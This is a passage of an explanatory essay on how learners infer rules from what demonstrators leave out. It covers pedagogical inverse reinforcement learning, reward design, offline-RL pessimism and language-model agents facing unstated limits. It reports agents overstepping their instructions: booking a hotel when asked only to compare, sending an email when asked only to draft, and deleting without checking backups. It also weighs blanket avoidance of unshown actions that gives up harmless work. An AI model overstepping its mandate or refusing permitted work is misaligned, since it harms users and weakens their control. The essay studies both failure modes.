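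## Do teachers choose what they leave out, and what if the learner misreads them?

A learner can treat an omission as a message only if the demonstrator chose what to leave out. In the rectangle game, teachers chose their points carefully, but teaching was their only task. Someone demonstrating how to cross a floor also wants to reach the other side. Ho and colleagues designed the coloured floor to test whether people do a task differently when they want someone to learn from it.

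### Doing a task and showing it

Working out rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Most methods assume that the demonstrator is only doing the task. Ho and colleagues add a demonstrator who is also showing it, in what they call pedagogical inverse reinforcement learning. The model has three steps, where j is a path and R is one possible set of rewards:

1. Calculate P_do(j | R), the probability that someone simply doing the task would take path j if the rewards were R. As in the detour calculations, better actions are more probable but mistakes can happen.
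2. Calculate what an observer would conclude from each path if he thought she was only doing the task: P_observe(R | j) ∝ P_do(j | R) P(R).
3. Make the demonstrator favour paths that would lead this observer to the truth: P_show(j | R) ∝ [P_observe(R | j)]^α.

The third step is the teacher's equation from the toy example, with a path in place of the demonstration. A path is evidence even when no one is trying to teach with it, because people tend to walk where they incur no penalty. The demonstrator uses this tendency to choose a path that will be easy to interpret.

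In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Those in the "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Those in the "show" group earned a bonus based on how well a partner watching them would do. Two of the goals could each be reached by a route that pointed clearly to that goal or by one that stayed ambiguous for longer. Out of three trials with each of these goals, the show group took the clearer route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for the do group. The show group favored the clearer route even though the end of the path would reveal the goal.

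The second experiment used the coloured floor, with 29 people in each group after two exclusions. Everyone knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own crossing. The "show" group also earned the points that a watcher would win on a different floor.

| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Revisits to tiles | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Variety of colours stepped on (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
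| Share of visits that were to coloured tiles, after the first coloured tile | 82% | 87% |

Entropy is zero if all of a person's coloured steps fall on one colour, and it rises as the steps spread more evenly across colours. People who were demonstrating wandered through several safe colours, stayed on them when they could have used white, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. Their extra steps took time, but they won as many points as the other group.

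### Why an unvisited colour then suggests danger

Someone who is only crossing the floor has little reason to step on purple unless it is on her way, but someone who is showing the floor to a learner has a reason to step on it if it is safe, because that is the clearest evidence she can give. If purple is dangerous, stepping on it would lose her points and mislead the learner, so she has to leave it out. The learner should therefore expect her to step on purple if it is safe and avoid it if it isn't.

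*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a simpler case. A robot knows it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. A person can cross equally well by either route. If grass is allowed, a person who is only trying to get across uses it half the time, while one who wants to show that it is allowed always uses it. The table applies Bayes' rule to this case and adds a teacher who follows the equation above with α = 1.

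| What she is doing | Chance that she would keep to the pavement if grass were allowed | Belief that grass is off limits after she keeps to the pavement, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Walking somewhere that only the pavement leads | 1 | 50% |
| Walking, with two equally good routes | 0.50 | 67% |
| Showing, with α at 1 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Showing, always by the clearest route | 0 | 100% |

Learners can benefit from a lesson without any of this reasoning. Ho and colleagues gave people's paths to a standard algorithm, maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. The algorithm recovered the true rewards better from the "show" paths than from the "do" paths. A path through the safe colours gives plenty of direct evidence about them, even to a learner who infers nothing special from the colours it leaves out.

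### What observers make of a demonstration

Two years later, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, tested how people interpret these paths. They used 464 crossings, half from each group. New participants each watched one crossing and judged whether each of the three colours was safe. The researchers told half of them that their partner "knows that you are watching and is trying to show you" which colours were safe, and told the others nothing about the partner's intentions. Four people judged each crossing, two under each instruction.

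A crossing meant as a lesson multiplied the observer's odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, while telling the observer that it was a lesson multiplied them by only 1.14. So observers gained much more from what the demonstrator did than from knowing why she did it. This comparison probably understates the value of knowing, because observers who weren't told it was a lesson still heard that they would see a demonstration from a partner, and some may have guessed. The figures also combine colours the demonstrator stepped on with colours she avoided, so we can't tell from them how much observers inferred from omissions.

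The researchers found no sign that the instruction worked differently for the two kinds of crossing. Observers told that an ordinary crossing was a lesson were therefore not noticeably less accurate. The instruction did make observers more confident, by an average of 3.6 points out of 100.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, added an experiment in which demonstrators could lose points by showing what a tile did. Eighty people crossed a floor with green tiles that could throw them over the next tile. "Strong" green tiles did this three quarters of the time and "weak" ones a quarter of the time. People who landed on red lost ten points. Those who wanted a partner to learn whether their green tiles were strong or weak jumped more often, and a larger share of their jumps risked landing on red. It makes little sense to try to jump over red from a weak tile, so even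 a failed attempt is evidence that the demonstrator believes the tile is strong. By the same reasoning, a teacher who never attempts such a jump gives her partner some reason to think the tile is weak.

The 320 people who watched these crossings had more than twice the odds of identifying the tile correctly when the demonstrator had been showing. Telling them she was trying to teach made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that this information could help only a little because the observers had just two possibilities to choose between, compared with eight on the coloured floor.

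The same work reanalyses an experiment by Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) in which an adult's intentions mattered more. Infants watched an adult turn on a light by touching it with the head, while the adult's hands either rested free on the table or held a blanket. Only the adult with free hands could have pressed the light in the usual way instead. When the adult had first looked at the infants and called them by name, the infants copied the head movement more if the adult's hands had been free. When the adult had not engaged them first, the researchers detected no such difference.

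In the model, an observer who is being taught reasons that an adult with free hands would have used them if hands were good enough. The observer treats the missing hand movement as evidence because the adult could have made it and was trying to teach. But the infants need only have concluded that using the head was a better way to work the light, not that using their hands was forbidden.

### Assuming a lesson where there is none

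The grass example also shows how this reasoning can go wrong. If the person is only walking and happens to choose the pavement, a robot that assumes she is teaching becomes certain that grass is off limits. If she is teaching and the robot assumes she is only walking, it becomes just 67% confident that grass is off limits, when it could have been certain.

Milli and Dragan prove that the first mismatch never does better than the second. They call a person who is only doing the task literal and one who is teaching pedagogic. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching a literal robot. The person and the robot share a payoff, such as the accuracy of the robot's conclusion. The proof has three steps:

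1. A pedagogic robot responds in the best possible way to a pedagogic person, so that pair does at least as well as a literal robot with a pedagogic person.
2. A pedagogic person adjusts her behaviour to help a literal robot, so that pair does at least as well as a literal robot with a literal person.
3. A literal robot responds in the best possible way to a literal person, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

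The proof holds even for clumsy teachers, as long as their teaching doesn't make a literal robot do worse. Suppose the robot starts 80% confident that grass is allowed, and we score it on how often its best guess is right.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person is only walking | 80% | 60% |
| Person is showing, always by the clearest route | 80% | 100% |

The literal robot always guesses that grass is allowed, because one walk on the pavement isn't enough to change its guess. The pedagogic robot guesses that grass is off limits whenever it sees someone on the pavement. It is always right with a teacher, but with an ordinary walker it is wrong half the time when grass is allowed.

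The proof compares the 80% in the bottom left of the table with the 60% in the top right. These figures involve different people as well as different robots, and a learner can't choose whether the person in front of him is a teacher. He needs to know how much he would gain or lose from each assumption with the same person. Here, if he assumes the person is teaching, he gains 20 points if he is right and loses 20 if he is wrong, so the assumption is worth making only if he thinks the person is more likely than not to be teaching. In other tasks, the gain and the loss will differ, and the proof doesn't establish which is larger.

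### Real teachers are less consistent than the model

Milli and Dragan's reanalysis of the coloured floor makes a stronger case for the literal robot. They gave the 58 people's crossings to both kinds of robot and recorded how often each picked the correct floor out of eight. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot with ordinary crossings did significantly worse than the literal robot with lessons. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, though that difference was small enough to be chance.

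The pedagogic robot did better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so its trouble with real teachers must have come from how they differ from the model. One difference is that some people in the "show" group may not have been teaching much. The literal model fit 89.7% of the "do" group better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the "show" group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

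This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the model in ways the study did not identify. A learner who assumes he is being taught relies on details of how teachers behave, such as how often they leave out a safe colour. If he gets those details wrong, he may draw a confident conclusion from an omission that meant little.

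A model of teachers that predicts their behaviour better won't necessarily help. Milli and Dragan allowed each action to come from either the literal or the pedagogic model. This mixture fitted the "show" group far better than either model alone, but a robot that used it was no more accurate. They explain how this can happen with an example of the following form. Suppose a learner has records of nine walks by three routes:

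| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple safe | 2 walks | 1 walk | none |
| Purple dangerous | none | 2 walks | 4 walks |

One model of the walkers matches these proportions exactly. A second swaps routes 2 and 3 in the bottom row, which makes the nine walks a quarter as probable. Only route 2 leaves any doubt about whether purple is dangerous. If the learner starts with even odds, the accurate model gives him a 50% chance of danger after route 2, while the inaccurate one gives him 67%, which matches the records. The inaccurate model's advantage depends on those starting odds. Danger was twice as common as safety in the records, and a learner who knew that would do better with the accurate model. The example still shows that a learner can predict most of what a demonstrator does without learning how to interpret the few actions that matter.

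Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate assumptions about teachers.

### When it helps to assume a teacher

Ouyang and Frank reached a more favourable result. They gave two learning programs the example strings that people had chosen for their lessons. Only one program assumed that a helpful teacher had picked the strings. It generally did better than the other, sometimes by a wide margin (0.80 against 0.25 at one setting), and at worst did about as well.

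The conditions were easier than on the coloured floor. Everyone who supplied examples had agreed to teach, the programs had to choose among only three rules at a time, and the program's model of teaching drew on real lessons. Even so, teachers labelled 6.6% of their examples wrongly, and Ouyang and Frank warn that such errors could be especially damaging to a learner who expects help.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply more directly to Milli and Dragan in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. At one point, the first shape needs a block at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 25% chance that the person wants the first shape. She does, so she puts a block at the side.

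A literal robot reasons that she would certainly do this for the first shape and half the time for the second. Its belief in the first shape rises only to 40%, so it places the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. She had no better move, since a block on top would have ruled out the first shape. When the robot's initial belief in the first shape is below one third, nothing she does at that point can raise it above one half, a limit that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call an inference ceiling.

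A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put her block on top, because that could not be mistaken for building the first. The demonstrator left the top empty, so the robot infers that she wants the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in tasks where each goal can have its own distinguishing action.

The danger is that someone who wants the second shape may put her block at the side without thinking. If people don't try to signal, the pedagogic robot in this example builds the right shape 62.5% of the time, and the literal robot 75%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a person can make the pedagogic robot build either shape by choosing her move, so she has more control over it and can correct it more easily, whether or not its model of her is accurate.

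This argument works well when a robot is helping someone who can watch what it does and learn how it interprets her. It doesn't apply to a man watching a woman who doesn't know he is there, because she can't adjust her route to how he interprets it. He can rely only on his estimate of whether she is teaching.

### Teachers who misjudge the learner

Even someone who is trying to teach may leave out the wrong things because she misjudges what the learner knows or how he learns. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, studied how teachers decide what to reveal. In their task, the teacher sees a map of points joined by one-way connections, with a reward at each point, and the route a learner took through it. The learner knows only some of the connections, and the teacher may reveal one more.

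When a learner passes up a better route, he probably didn't know about one of its connections, and a good teacher can use that to work out which connection is most worth revealing. A cruder method is to reveal the connection between the points with the highest rewards, without considering what the learner knows. In earlier work with the same task, people fell into two groups, a higher-scoring one that reasoned about the learner and a lower-scoring one that used shortcuts. Harootonian and colleagues tested language models that newer ones have since replaced. Most scored close to the better group, and the model of an ideal teacher described their choices best.

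If a teacher reasons about the learner, he can infer that she left out the other connections because they would help him less or because he probably knows them. If she uses the shortcut, he can infer only that they lead to smaller rewards. In either case, the omission isn't evidence that a connection doesn't exist, since the rules let her reveal only one.

Harootonian and colleagues also tried to improve the language models' teaching by first asking them to mark three connections that the learner probably did not know. The models did this sensibly, but their later teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. The same exercise had helped people. A teacher can therefore identify what a learner doesn't know and still choose the wrong thing to show.

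People who teach robots have a further difficulty because robots do not learn as people do. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) cites studies in which a demonstration's success depended on how accurately the teacher understood how the robot learns. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) cites evidence that teachers' misunderstandings of robots are systematic, and treats differences in how people teach as a clue to what they think the robot is doing. If so, a robot could learn to allow for its teachers' mistakes, for example by expecting them to leave out warnings they think it doesn't need.

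### When the learner doesn't know whether it is a lesson

A learner who is unsure whether an omission was meant to teach him something can average over the possibilities. Take the toy that squeaks (A) and may also light up (B). If he thinks there is an even chance that the demonstrator never found B, his belief in "only A" after one round of reasoning is 0.60 instead of 0.75. Further rounds can't take it above 0.67, because a demonstrator who doesn't know about B will always leave it out. Suppose he also thinks there is only an even chance that she is teaching, and that otherwise she would squeak the toy for fun whatever else it did. The chance that she is both knowledgeable and teaching is then one in four, and his belief after one round is only 0.55.

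The learner can use the same reasoning to infer what the demonstrator knew. If he is sure she was teaching and later finds the light himself, the probability that she knew about it falls from 0.50 to 0.25, since a teacher who knew would probably have shown it. He should therefore give less weight to what she leaves out of her next lesson.

Ho and colleagues built an observer of this kind in *Communication in Action*. It starts out unsure about both the rewards and the demonstrator's intentions, and learns about them together from her path. It gave a higher probability of teaching to people who really had been showing, by 0.09 on the coloured floor and 0.17 on the floor with jumps. A path therefore contains some evidence of its own purpose, though on the coloured floor not much. A learner can usually see more than the path, and several signs should change how much he infers from an omission:

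- What she knows, and whether she finished. As with the naive adult and the interrupted teacher, ignorance or an interruption can explain an omission by itself.
- How much time she has. A teacher with a minute to spare will show what matters most, so the learner can infer that the rest matters less to her, but not that there is nothing else.

- Whom she is addressing. If she waits until the learner is looking, she probably wants him to learn something. If she is teaching an expert, she may leave out things that a beginner needs.
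- Whether she takes steps that serve no task. On the coloured floor, people who were only crossing hardly ever returned to a tile, so someone who walks back and forth over the same two colours is probably showing that they are safe.

Mayn, Loy and Demberg's *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* found that people's interpretations of ambiguous messages from children and adults depended on how well they thought the speaker could reason. A learner who watches a small child demonstrate a toy should therefore hesitate to conclude that the child planned what to leave out. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes a test of whether language models make a related distinction. A teacher either corrects the model's translation on purpose or accidentally reveals her own, and the test measures how far the model revises its answer in each case.

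Learners should take particular care in interpreting steps that serve no task, because the detour argument assumes that the demonstrator wants to reach her goal efficiently. In the earlier example, one long detour round purple raised the learner's belief in a ban from 5% to 75%. But suppose there is an even chance that she took the longer route to show him that cyan is safe, and would have done so whether or not purple was allowed. The probability of the detour if purple is permitted then rises from 0.018 to about 0.51, and his belief in a ban should rise only to 9%. A learner can therefore infer a prohibition that doesn't exist by mistaking a lesson for an ordinary crossing, or by making the reverse mistake.

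## When should a learner keep out of a state it was never shown?

Even after allowing for these doubts about the demonstrator, the learner has only a probability that purple is banned, and he must choose a route. Suppose he watched the woman cross a floor once, and a route through purple was just as short as the one she took. By the detour calculation, his belief in a ban has risen from 5% to 9.5%. He thinks purple is probably permitted, but it may still be sensible to avoid it.

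A learner can avoid a state for now without believing that it is forbidden. If he believed in a ban, he would have reason to warn other people and to object when they broke it, as the three-year-olds did with the puppet Max. But a learner who is only keeping off purple until he knows more has no grounds for objecting. If another person steps on it, he should watch what happens, because he may find out that he can use it too.

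### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that a state is forbidden, H the harm of entering it if it is, and B the benefit of entering it if it isn't. The learner should avoid the state when

pH > (1 − p)B

Suppose stepping on purple would save the learner a walk worth 5 points if purple is permitted, but lose it 100 points if purple is banned. If the probability of a ban, p, is 0.095, the learner's expected loss is 9.5 points if it enters and about 4.5 if it stays out. It should therefore keep off purple, even though purple is probably permitted.

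The two losses are equal when p is B/(H + B), which here is 5/105, or 4.8%. His original 5% was slightly above that, so he should already have kept off purple. The crossing therefore changed his belief but not what he should do. If the loss from breaking the ban were only 20, he would lose 1.9 on average by entering with his updated belief, and he should step on purple.

He may also be able to ask whether purple is permitted. A reliable answer removes both losses, because he will then enter only if it is. Without an answer, his best choice is to avoid purple and lose 4.5 on average, so asking is better if it loses him less than that.

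| Probability of a ban | Expected loss from entering | Expected loss from avoiding | Best choice without asking | Most that an answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 4.95 | Enter | 1.0 |
| 0.048 | 4.8 | 4.8 | Either | 4.8 |
| 0.095 | 9.5 | 4.5 | Avoid | 4.5 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 2.5 | Avoid | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 1.25 | Avoid | 1.25 |

An answer is worth most when entering and avoiding are equally bad, not when the learner is most uncertain. At even odds he would avoid purple anyway, and there is only a 50% chance that the answer would let him gain the 5 points. An unreliable answer is worth less. If the person he asks would wrongly approve a forbidden tile one time in ten, then at a p of 0.095 he still loses 0.95 points on average, and asking is worth at most about 3.6.

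### Marking down what the data never showed

Machine-learning methods have to make the same choice, though few calculate it this way. Offline reinforcement learning trains a program on a fixed set of recordings, without letting it try actions itself. For each action in each state, the program estimates a Q-value, the total reward it can expect from taking that action and continuing from there. The recordings correct bad estimates only for the actions they contain, so a program that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick one it has overestimated.

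Suppose a program correctly estimates that a recorded action is worth 5. Nine other actions never appear in the recordings. Each is worth 4, but the program's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the nine estimates will average about 8.5, and the program will choose an unrecorded action 98% of the time. If it first subtracts 6 from each of those nine estimates, it will choose an unrecorded action less than 9% of the time.

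Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) review several forms of this pessimism in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. Conservative Q-learning lowers the Q-values of actions outside the data. Other methods keep the program's behaviour close to the recorded behaviour, or build the penalty into a learned model of how the world responds. An unrecorded action gets a low score because its value is uncertain, so the low score isn't evidence of a rule against it.

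Papadopoulos and Vouros apply a similar idea to demonstrations by people who obeyed a constraint that the program doesn't know. Their program, SafeQIL, knows the task reward and can practise. A part of it called a discriminator estimates φ, the probability that a state is of the kind found in the demonstrations. The reward for a step is then roughly

φ × (task reward) + (1 − φ) × ln φ

The second term is a penalty that grows as the state becomes less familiar. With a task reward of 1, a step scores 0.15 when φ is 0.5 and about −2.0 when φ is 0.1. SafeQIL also discourages the program from valuing an unfamiliar state above a similar demonstrated one, so the program is less likely to go there in expectation of a high reward. But an action that leads from an unfamiliar state back to a familiar one still scores well, so the program can learn to recover when it strays.

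Some earlier methods are stricter because they score a whole trajectory by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are safe. A trajectory of 50 steps, each 98% likely to be safe, then scores 36%, and a single strange step can get the whole trajectory rejected.

The researchers compared SafeQIL with other methods on four simulated robot tasks, using 40 human demonstrations of each. The table gives the average reward, followed by the average safety cost, which rises with violations of the constraint. SAC is a standard learning algorithm that ignores the constraint, and VICRL is a method for inferring it.

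| Task | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press the right button | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 7.5 / 0 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that VICRL tends to over-constrain the program in complex tasks until it fails. The results on the button and pushing tasks support this, but SafeQIL's reward was also negative in both. VICRL did better on the circling task, where the constraint was a simple boundary. In the complicated tasks, marking down unfamiliar states lost less reward than inferring a constraint, but people did all four tasks without violations.

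### Rewards written for a different place

A designer who writes a reward for a robot also leaves things out. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that was built for grass and dirt paths but later encounters lava. The designer gave lava no penalty because she didn't expect any. A robot that takes her reward literally will score lava at zero and cross it whenever that route is shorter.

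Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. For each of many possible true rewards, the robot calculates how likely the designer would have been to write the reward she did, assuming she chose it to produce good behaviour in the setting she had in mind. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each true reward is.

Suppose the robot initially assigns a 10% probability to lava being disastrous. If the original setting had no lava, the designer would have written the same reward either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. If there had been lava on the direct route and she had still left out a penalty, the robot should become much more confident that lava is harmless. As with the coloured floor, the omission is evidence only if the setting gave her an opportunity to show that lava was bad.

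Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot off the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add a cautious planner. It draws a sample of plausible rewards and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them. If the sample includes a reward that makes lava disastrous, the planner will avoid lava however unlikely that reward is. The less cautious rule above would allow crossing if H is 100, B is 5 and p is 0.001, because the expected loss from crossing is 0.1, while going round gives up almost 5.

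### Asking for the missing demonstration

A learner who can influence what the demonstrator does next can ask her for a more informative crossing. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate this for robots. Their algorithm uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a best guess and a measure of uncertainty at every point. It works as follows:

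1. Find the points where existing demonstrations pressed up against the unknown limit, and estimate which way the boundary faces there.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to these points and draw several possible boundaries from it.
3. On each possible boundary, find the point where the model is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal so that an efficient route between them would probably brush against the boundary at that point.
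5. Obtain a demonstration between them, add it to the data and repeat.

The algorithm thus creates an opportunity that didn't exist before. If purple lies in a far corner, asking the woman to walk between two points on either side of it may immediately show whether purple is forbidden. She can answer without breaking any rule. The algorithm may propose a start or goal that is itself forbidden, since it accepts some points that it estimates are only 55% or even 30% likely to be safe, but a demonstrator who knows the rule can decline.

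Qiu and colleagues compared their algorithm with one that chose starts and goals at random. In a simulation of a quadcopter avoiding an hourglass-shaped obstacle, their algorithm correctly classified 99.2% of 27,000 points, against 94.2% for random choice, so it made about one seventh as many errors. For three obstacles in a simulation of a simple wheeled vehicle, its accuracy was 99.6% to 100%, against 94.9% to 99.1% for random choice.

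The demonstrators in these simulations were programs that took efficient routes. A person would tire of requests and sometimes take a poor route, which the algorithm could mistake for evidence of a limit. The algorithm also chooses its requests by uncertainty alone, regardless of how useful the answer would be. By the rule above, it isn't worth asking about a corner that no task will require the robot to enter.

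### What blanket avoidance gives up

The simplest policy is to avoid everything that no demonstration contains. Its main problem is that demonstrations can cover very little. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) builds tests for AI agents from 303 actions in Apple's Shortcuts, a tool for automating phones. Those actions can form about 28 million sequences of three. A thousand demonstrations, each of a different sequence, would cover less than 0.004% of them, and an agent restricted to those thousand sequences would be of little use.

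If a learner avoided every action it was never shown, most of what it avoided would be harmless. If an action has a 1% chance of being banned, with a harm of 100 if it is and a benefit of 5 if it isn't, avoiding it loses 4.95 on average and taking it loses 1. An agent that avoids thousands of such actions gives up far more benefit than the harm it prevents.

Blanket avoidance also fails in new settings. If every route to yellow crosses a colour that the woman's floor lacked, a learner who avoids all such colours has to stay put and give up the ten points. Staying put isn't always safe either. A driver whose engine stalls on a level crossing shouldn't stay in the car just because he has never seen anyone deal with that situation. He has to compare unfamiliar options and choose the least bad one.

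A learner can also lose less by trying a state once than by avoiding it indefinitely. Suppose he would notice at once if purple were banned, lose the 100 points and never step on it again. He loses 9.5 points on average by trying it, but only once. Avoiding it loses him 4.5 points on every crossing, so trying it is better if he expects to cross at least three times.

Defenders of avoidance can reply that this calculation assumes he can recover from his mistake. If the harm is irreversible, he may learn from it too late for the lesson to be useful, whereas he can stop avoiding purple whenever he likes. Suppose he has ten crossings ahead of him and will find out after the first, without having to try it, whether purple is banned. He loses 4.5 on average by avoiding it once and risks 9.5 by trying it straight away, so he should wait. If he would never find out, he would lose 45 by avoiding it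 on all ten crossings, and trying it would be better even if the harm were permanent, provided that the figure of 100 included all of that harm. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest when he expects to learn more.

He may also not know how large the harm is. Suppose that if purple is banned, the harm from stepping on it has a 90% chance of being 10 and a 10% chance of being 1,000. If he used only the more likely figure, his expected loss would be 0.95 and he would step on purple. But the average harm is 109, which raises his expected loss to 10.4 and gives him a reason to keep off. This is one justification for the reluctance people showed in Nichols and Gaus's experiments to presume that a potentially harmful act is allowed.

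### Language-model agents and unstated limits

Language-model agents regularly have to decide whether to take actions that their instructions don't mention. *HINTBench* (2026) gives examples of agents going too far. One is asked to compare three hotels and books one, and another is asked to draft a rejection email and sends it.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks in which the user left a requirement unstated but would expect the agent to respect it. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space would not want it to delete active projects or files that have no backup. The agent could discover such requirements by exploring the phone, but it couldn't ask the user. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. On the 56 tasks that risked severe, irreversible harm, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 50%.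 Newer models have since replaced both.

These figures don't mean the agents overstepped half the time. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the easiest tasks were missing. Some requirements were for things the agent should have done, such as turning on larger text for a user with poor sight, so failing them wasn't overstepping. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of a task's requirements.

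The researchers also examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have found the information it needed. The agent often acted without looking for it. Checking whether a file has a backup takes almost no effort, and deleting the file may be irreversible, so these agents skipped checks that were clearly worth making.

The experiment concerns what requests leave out, and demonstrations leave out different things. A user who deletes three old files while an agent watches also shows which files she leaves alone. If she had each of those files open in front of her and was trying to free up space, leaving them is some evidence that she wants to keep them, which a request to delete old documents would not provide.

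### What developers tell models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example of a misunderstanding in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI asks its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, and to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse.

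OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally, which fails in cases users did not anticipate, and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgement with the model's. OpenAI therefore adopts neither natural liberty nor residual prohibition as a general rule for what a user leaves unsaid.

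It recommends something closer to the rule for asking. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should state its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is costly. In one of OpenAI's examples, if the bank details have changed, an agent that pays bills automatically should check before paying.

The rule gives the same answer with plausible numbers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the new details are fraudulent, the bill is for $2,000 and paying late would cost $20. The expected loss is $100 from paying immediately and $19 from holding the payment. Asking is worthwhile if it costs less than $19. Dozens of earlier payments to the old account don't show that the user permits payments to a new one, because until now there was no new account to pay.

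KIberblick also reports that models should not treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says so. They should distinguish the user's statements from their own inferences, and should never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level of authority. A model that followed this guidance could avoid an action because of what a user had not done, but would have to drop that caution once the user asked for the action.

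OpenAI also tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now lets users override its separate guidance on controlling side effects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

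Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The changed bank details are an easy case, because a quick question could prevent a large loss. A harder case is an agent tidying a photo library whose owner has always deleted blurred pictures but never a duplicate. She may want to keep the duplicates or may not have noticed them. Moving them to a folder she can restore them from would lower H enough for the agent to act without asking, but if it can only delete them permanently, it should ask first or leave them alone.
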